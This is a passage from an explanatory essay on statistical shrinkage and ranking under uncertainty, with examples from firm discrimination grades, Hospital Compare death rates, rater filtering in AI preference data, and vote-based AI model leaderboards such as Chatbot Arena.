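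Their loss concerns pairs of firms. Putting a pair in the right order earns $\lambda$, putting it in the wrong order costs 1, and calling it a tie earns nothing. If $\pi$ is the probability that firm A discriminates more than firm B, giving A the worse grade has an expected payoff of $\lambda\pi-(1-\pi)$. This is positive only if

$$\pi > \frac{1}{1+\lambda}$$

Kline and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.25, which makes ordering two firms wrongly four times as bad as ordering them correctly is good. An analyst should then rank one firm as worse than another only when at least 80% sure that it is.

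Grades must also be consistent across all firms, which produces more ties. Suppose the probability that A is worse than B is 70%, as is the probability that B is worse than C, and the probability that A is worse than C is 85%. If A and C were the only firms, they should get different grades. But with B included, giving A and C different grades means that B's grade must differ from at least one of theirs. Separating A from C gains 0.0625, while separating B from either one loses 0.125, so it is best to give all three firms the same grade.

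For the 97 firms in the main analysis, the method produced only three grades. The expected share of misordered pairs was 3.9%, but the grades had an expected correlation of 0.21 with the true ranking. The average gap in contact rates was 24% for firms with the worst grade and 3% for those with the best. If $\lambda$ were 1, every firm would get its own grade. The problem would then resemble an election among the firms, with the probability that one firm is worse than another taking the place of a vote share.

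Kline and colleagues also interpret $\lambda$ by supposing that some readers already know which of two firms discriminates less but will follow a published ranking anyway. A wrong ranking misleads these readers, who would otherwise have chosen correctly. If they make up a share $q$ of the audience, the right value is $\lambda=(1-q)/(1+q)$, so a value of 0.25 would suit an audience of whom 60% already know the answer. In an appendix, Kline and colleagues also consider losses that grow with the difference between the two firms, so that reversing two nearly equal firms adds little to the loss.

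Adding information about each firm's industry raised the correlation with the true ranking to 0.46 and the expected share of misordered pairs to 5.6%. Nine firms received the worst grade, up from two. Jobseekers may welcome the more informative grades, but a firm that treats applicants fairly in an industry that mostly doesn't has the same complaint as the applicant whose test score Kelley's formula shrank toward a low group mean.

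### Hospital Compare

Patients and hospitals had similarly opposed interests in Hospital Compare, a website where Medicare, the American health insurance program for older people, published hospitals' death rates. Its model shrank each hospital's rate toward the national rate, and did so most for hospitals with few patients. Silber, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2010), in *The Hospital Compare Mortality Model and the Volume–Outcome Relationship*, found that this understated heart attack deaths at small hospitals, which tend to do worse than large ones.

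Suppose the national death rate is 15%, small hospitals average 20%, and one small hospital has so few patients that the model gives its own record a weight of only 10%. If that hospital's observed rate is 20%, its published rate is 15.5%. A patient comparing it with a large hospital at 16% would choose the small one, although the best guess about its death rate is 20%. Shrinking its rate toward the average for small hospitals instead of the national average would correct this.

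Using the average for small hospitals as the target would be unfair to an unusually good small hospital, because its rating would be based mostly on how other small hospitals perform. If its true rate is 14%, its published rate would average 19.4%, compared with 14.9% if the target were the national rate.

Patients can die if they choose the wrong hospital, so their loss should count for more when the numbers are meant to help them choose. The balance changes if Medicare uses the same numbers to penalize a hospital, because the decision then depends on what that hospital has done, and a false accusation could deprive a community of a good hospital. A regulator can serve both purposes by giving patients predictions that account for hospital size, and by requiring strong evidence from a hospital's own record before penalizing it.

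### Removing raters from the pool

Developers face a similar choice when they clean their data. The people who collected the DICES safety ratings and the five million votes on image generators faced this choice when they cleaned theirs.

Suppose a developer tests raters on yes-or-no cases with known answers and wants to remove the least accurate tenth. Raters' true accuracy has a mean of 85% and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, so the cutoff is 78.6%. One rater has answered 15 of 20 test cases correctly (75%), and another has answered 154 of 200 (77%).

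| | 15 of 20 correct | 154 of 200 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Raw accuracy | 75% | 77% |
| Posterior mean | 82% | 79% |
| Chance of being in the worst tenth | 20% | 49% |

Ranking by raw accuracy would remove the rater with 20 cases first, though this rater is probably the more accurate of the two. Even the other rater has only about a 50% chance of being in the worst tenth. With a 20% limit on false removals, a developer considering just these two would remove neither and test both further.

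For questions of fact, the developer may not need to remove any raters. If a rater is right 77% of the time, whichever answer is correct, and errs independently of the others, each response more than triples the odds in favor of the answer chosen. An aggregator that uses estimated error rates can give this rater less weight and still benefit from the responses. Removal makes more sense for people who click at random, coordinate their votes, or cost more than their answers are worth.

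When raters are expressing values, a limit on the false discovery rate may not protect the people who most need it. Suppose a developer removes 100 of 1,000 raters and 20% of the removals are expected to be mistakes, so about 20 of those removed are careful raters. If they are spread evenly across the pool, losing them hardly changes the mix of opinions among the 900 raters who remain. But if all 20 belong to a minority of 50, the minority loses 40% of its members. This can easily happen when the developer measures reliability by agreement with the majority, as the simulation by Ivey and colleagues suggested.

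A developer can reduce the danger by judging raters on things that don't depend on their opinions, such as implausibly fast answers, failures on cases with known answers, or contradictory answers to a repeated question. It can also count removals separately for each group. The argument that Mogstad and colleagues make about teachers also applies to raters when those removed lose their income or their only say in how a system behaves.

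### Leaderboards built from votes

Public leaderboards rank AI models by asking people to choose between two models' answers and fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the votes. Each AI model gets one rating, usually with a margin of error, but those margins don't show how confidently one can order a particular pair of them.

Ragain, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2018), in *Improving pairwise comparison models using Empirical Bayes shrinkage*, explain the problem with American football. Teams mostly play others in their own conference, so a season's results may rank two teams in the same conference reliably but give little information about teams in different conferences. In general, the variance of the difference between two ratings is

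$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat r_i-\hat r_j)=V_i+V_j-2\operatorname{cov}(\hat r_i,\hat r_j)$$

Suppose every model's rating has a standard error of 10 points. If two models have often faced the same opponents, their errors might have a correlation of 0.9, and the difference between their ratings would have a standard error of 4.5 points. If the two models belong to groups that have rarely met, the correlation might be −0.9, and the standard error would be 19.5 points. Ragain and colleagues use these covariances to decide how much to shrink the ratings. On real data from surveys and sports, the shrunken ratings predicted new comparisons better than the usual ones.

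Developers can also gain from luck by choosing which results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena, a popular voting site, before releasing Llama 4. If 27 variants are equally good and their ratings have independent errors with a standard error of 8 points, the highest rating will be about 16 points too high on average. Shrinkage could remove this advantage if the site used all 27 results, because they would show that the variants hardly differ. It can't do so reliably if the site has only the winner's result, as one more entry in the public pool.

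The top of a leaderboard can also depend on very few votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, found that removing a well-chosen 0.003% of the votes can change which model is first on Chatbot Arena. So a site that removes suspicious voters may decide the winner, even if it removes almost nobody.

How much this matters depends on who uses the ranking. A company that wants a good model loses very little by picking the second-best of two nearly equal ones, so it can choose the model with the highest posterior mean. First place may bring a model's developer a lot of publicity and sales, so developers have more reason to want protection against a wrong ranking. The rule from the discrimination report card would provide some. Suppose the difference between two ratings has a standard error of 8 points and nothing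 else is known about the models. A 5-point lead then gives a 73% chance that the leader is better, and the two should share a grade. A 10-point lead gives an 89% chance, which is enough to give them different grades.

More votes would make ties rarer. The five million votes on image generators come to nearly 100,000 per model if spread evenly over about a hundred models. That is enough to estimate a model's average win rate with a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points, so shrinkage and tail probabilities hardly affect the order. Voters with opposite tastes would still disagree about which model is best, and a single leaderboard can only rank the models by some compromise between those tastes.
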